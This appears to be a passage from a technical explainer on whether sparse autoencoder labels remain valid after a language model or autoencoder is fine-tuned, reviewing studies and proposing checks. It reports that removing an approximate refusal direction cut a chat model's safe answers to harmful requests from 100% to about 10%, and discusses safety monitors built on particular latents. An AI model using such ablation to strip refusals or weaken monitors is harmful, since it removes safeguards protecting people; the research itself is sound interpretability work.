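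| Training tokens | Starting weights | Tokens seen | FVU | Decoder directions compared with Llama Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Llama Scope | 3.2 million | 0.005 (0.000–0.037) | close at every layer |
| Image | Llama Scope | 28.4 million | 0.037 (0.017–0.123) | far apart in early layers, closer in later ones |
| Full sequence | Llama Scope | 31.6 million | 0.032 (0.013–0.123) | far apart in early layers, closer in later ones |
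| Full sequence | random | 31.6 million | 0.050 (0.020–0.198) | cosine near zero |

The text-only autoencoders also converged fastest. They started with slightly more error in the earliest layers but came close to their final error almost immediately. The image and full-sequence versions improved slowly and levelled off at a higher error.

Naghashyar and colleagues attribute the difference to the network that converts images into vectors. In early layers, these vectors are still unlike the activations the language model produces for text, so latents for text concepts have to rotate substantially to reconstruct them. Deeper in the model, image and text activations become more alike.

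The text-only autoencoders trained on about a tenth as many tokens, which may explain some of their stability, but not all of it, because the full-sequence autoencoders stayed closer to the old directions in later layers despite training for longer. The FVU of 0.005 is less convincing because outlier activations on the first token can dominate the variance in Llama-3.1-8B. In such short questions, they would account for even more of it if the researchers counted that token as text.

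The last two rows compare starting weights using the same data and number of tokens. The old weights led to an FVU about a third lower. This comparison is missing for chat models.

Fine-tuning for conversation changes text activations but adds no new kind of input, so results for a chat model should be closer to the text-only results. The image results suggest that latents may not keep their base-model meaning when a fine-tuned model receives a kind of input that the base model never processed.

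### How far directions turn, and how much of it is noise

The LLaVA-MORE study plots its cosines by layer without listing values, but Batra and colleagues give figures for text-only training on PaliGemma 2. They compared each of about 426,000 latents with the old latent at the same index and with its closest match anywhere in the old dictionary. By this test, 96.41% of latents were preserved, 3.36% had rotated in place, and none had moved to another index. The remaining 0.23%, or 971 latents, had no close match.

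This is strong evidence that indices remain meaningful. The 971 unmatched latents are the closest published evidence that training reuses latents for something new, though the paper doesn't report whether they were dead before training.

The 96% figure overstates how many labels are safe to reuse. A quarter of the latents rotated by at least 28 degrees, the researchers' cut-off for selecting rotated latents, yet fewer than 4% fell outside the "preserved" group, so at least 21% of the dictionary rotated that far and still counted as preserved. The test also compares only the latents' directions, not what they fire on. Nearly half of the latents never fired on the visual questions, so many directions may have stayed the same because training did not affect them.

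Some of the rotation is noise. For eight layers, the researchers repeated the continued training with a different seed and data order. The cosine between each latent's two resulting directions averaged 0.93 and was below 0.9 for about 16% of latents. If each run turns a latent by an angle $\alpha$ from a common direction, and the two turns are unrelated, the cosine between the results is $\cos^2\alpha$. A value of 0.93 then corresponds to about 15 degrees of noise per run, more than half of the 28-degree cut-off. For the ten spatial latents that the researchers studied most closely, the cosine between runs averaged 0.98, so noise is unlikely to explain their rotation.

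A direction that stays close to its starting point is also weak evidence of meaning. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a JumpReLU autoencoder, trained from random weights, whose loss levelled off early while its decoder directions were still close to their starting values, which had no meaning to preserve. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given concept is below $e^{-737}$. So a latent that keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start will almost certainly never match that concept exactly.

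An autoencoder can reduce its error while staying close to its original directions, so high cosine similarity with them after a short fine-tuning run doesn't prove that the old labels are still right.

### When a frozen dictionary gives different latents

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used frozen autoencoders to study four fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope 2 and were trained on the activations of the starting model, which was already a chat model. Three copies were fine-tuned on 2,000 examples each, and the fourth, for tool calls, on 50.

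Chopra ran each copy and the starting model on the same held-out text and compared their raw activations and their vectors of latent strengths. The table gives the average cosine similarities at the end of training for the widest dictionary (262,000 latents).

| Fine-tuning task | Raw, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
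| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calls | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide substantial changes in meaning, but thresholds offer a less dramatic explanation. If a latent has a threshold of 1.0 and fine-tuning lowers its value before JumpReLU from 1.05 to 0.98, its strength drops from 1.05 to zero even though the concept is still present, as in the earlier toy case.

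Enough of these crossings could produce the lowest number in the table. Suppose 7 latents stay at 2.0, 20 fall from 1.05 to 0.98, and 20 others rise from 0.98 to 1.05. Before the threshold, the two sets of values have a cosine similarity of 0.999. After it, only the 7 strong latents are active in both models, and the similarity is

$$\frac{7 \times 2.0^2}{7 \times 2.0^2 + 20 \times 1.05^2} = \frac{28}{50.05} \approx 0.56$$

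No value changed by more than 0.07, and no latent changed its meaning.

However, the raw cosine can also stay high despite real change, because activations often share a large component that is the same on every token. If that component makes up 90% of the squared length and the rest has a cosine of only 0.6 between the two models, the total is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.96$. The raw figures may therefore understate the change from fine-tuning, while the latent figures may overstate it. Comparing the latents' values before the threshold, with the shared component removed, would help separate these two effects, but Chopra doesn't report this.

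The study's counts of latents that switched on or off don't settle whether latents keep their base-model meaning. Chopra looked for unusual directions of change and examined the ten latents that switched most often along each one. Refusal training had three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the count was 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. This ratio only reflects the number of directions, though Chopra reads it as a sign that safety training acts unusually early in the model.

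The refusal experiment by Galichin and colleagues gives better evidence that firing can change in ways that matter. They used one frozen autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B to list the 64 latents that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the base model and the 64 that did so in the chat model. Only five latents were on both lists. They then built an approximate refusal direction from each list and removed it from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat list cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the one built from the base list cut it only to about 70%.

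The comparison is imperfect because the prompts had different formats and the researchers read the latents at different tokens. Still, many latents on the chat list seem to have gained a role in refusal that a label based on the base model would probably omit. The autoencoder itself didn't change, so its labels can become outdated even if nobody retrains it.

### Checks before carrying over a label

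Comparing weights takes the least compute of any check. The owner computes the cosine similarity between each latent's old and new decoder directions, does the same for its encoder rows, and looks for large changes in its bias or threshold. EleutherAI, a research group, found that matching latents across separately trained autoencoders by encoder rows usually gave the same pairs as matching them by decoder directions. That doesn't rule out smaller encoder changes like the one in the example above. OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* release contains the encoder weights of the autoencoders for PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA-MORE, and the thresholds of those for PaliGemma 2, so anyone could run this comparison on them.

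The next check is whether the latent still fires on the same text. The owner runs the base model with the old autoencoder and the fine-tuned model with the new one, then correlates each latent's strengths over the same tokens $t$:

$$r_i = \text{corr}_t\!\left(f_i^{\text{old}}(\mathbf{x}_t^{\text{base}}),\; f_i^{\text{new}}(\mathbf{x}_t^{\text{fine-tuned}})\right)$$

If $r_i$ is low, running the old autoencoder on the fine-tuned model's activations helps find the cause. Comparing the resulting strengths with the old autoencoder's strengths on the base model shows how much fine-tuning the language model changed the latent's firing, and comparing them with the new autoencoder's strengths on the same fine-tuned activations shows how much the autoencoder's continued training changed it. Correlation ignores overall scale, so the owner should also compare average strengths. A rare latent should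 be tested on text chosen to make it fire, because otherwise a handful of tokens will determine the result.

Researchers have not agreed on a cut-off for $r_i$. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) uses correlation to follow latents between autoencoders trained at successive checkpoints of a model, and accepts a match at 0.5 or more. That threshold is too lenient for carrying labels through repeated updates. If version 1 of a latent correlates at 0.5 with version 2, and version 2 at 0.5 with version 3, the correlation between versions 1 and 3 can be as low as −0.5. Each new version should therefore be compared with the version that people labelled.

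Automatic labelling tests meaning more directly. Naghashyar and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to five examples on which a latent fired strongly and asked for a one-sentence description, then tested whether the description could pick out other examples. Latent 176 at layer 16 got the label "facing direction relations", which had an F1 score of 0.8. Scoring an old label on the new latent is a better test of whether it still applies than comparing it with a newly written label, since two descriptions of the same concept can use different words. The examples should include weak activations, because new cases appear there first when the threshold drops.

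Steering tests a latent's effect on the output by adding the old direction to the base model and the new direction to the fine-tuned model, then comparing how the text changes. A simpler test multiplies each direction by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it promotes. Kutsyk and colleagues used this kind of comparison in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, but the test misses any effect that passes through later layers. Reading the output also helps, because a score alone can mislead. When Batra and colleagues removed latents linked to unsafe answers, removing a minority of them made the model's text collapse instead of producing a refusal, and broken text can also lower the count of harmful answers.

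Researchers have applied only some of these checks to continued autoencoders:

| Check | After a change of language model | With the same language model |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | Bricken and colleagues, Naghashyar and colleagues, Batra and colleagues | Koriagin and colleagues |
| Encoder cosine | no published test found | Drori |
| Firing on the same text | no published test found | Drori, for the strongest examples |
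| New automatic labels | Naghashyar and colleagues, Batra and colleagues | Dugan and colleagues |
| Steering or removal | Bricken and colleagues, Naghashyar and colleagues, Batra and colleagues | no published test found |

The labelling and steering studies show what some of the new latents do, but they don't compare them with the old latents at the same index. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane and colleagues planned to count how many latents stay the same, change, appear or disappear after fine-tuning. Batra and colleagues made the closest such count for continued autoencoders, but they used only the latents' directions.

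Testing a random sample of the old labels is enough to estimate what share are still valid. If 360 of 400 sampled labels still score well on the new autoencoder, about 90% of all the labels are probably usable, give or take 3 percentage points. Sampling common and rare latents separately would show whether the failures are concentrated among the rare ones. An average of 90% is good enough for browsing a dictionary, but if a safety monitor depends on five particular latents, each of them needs all the checks.
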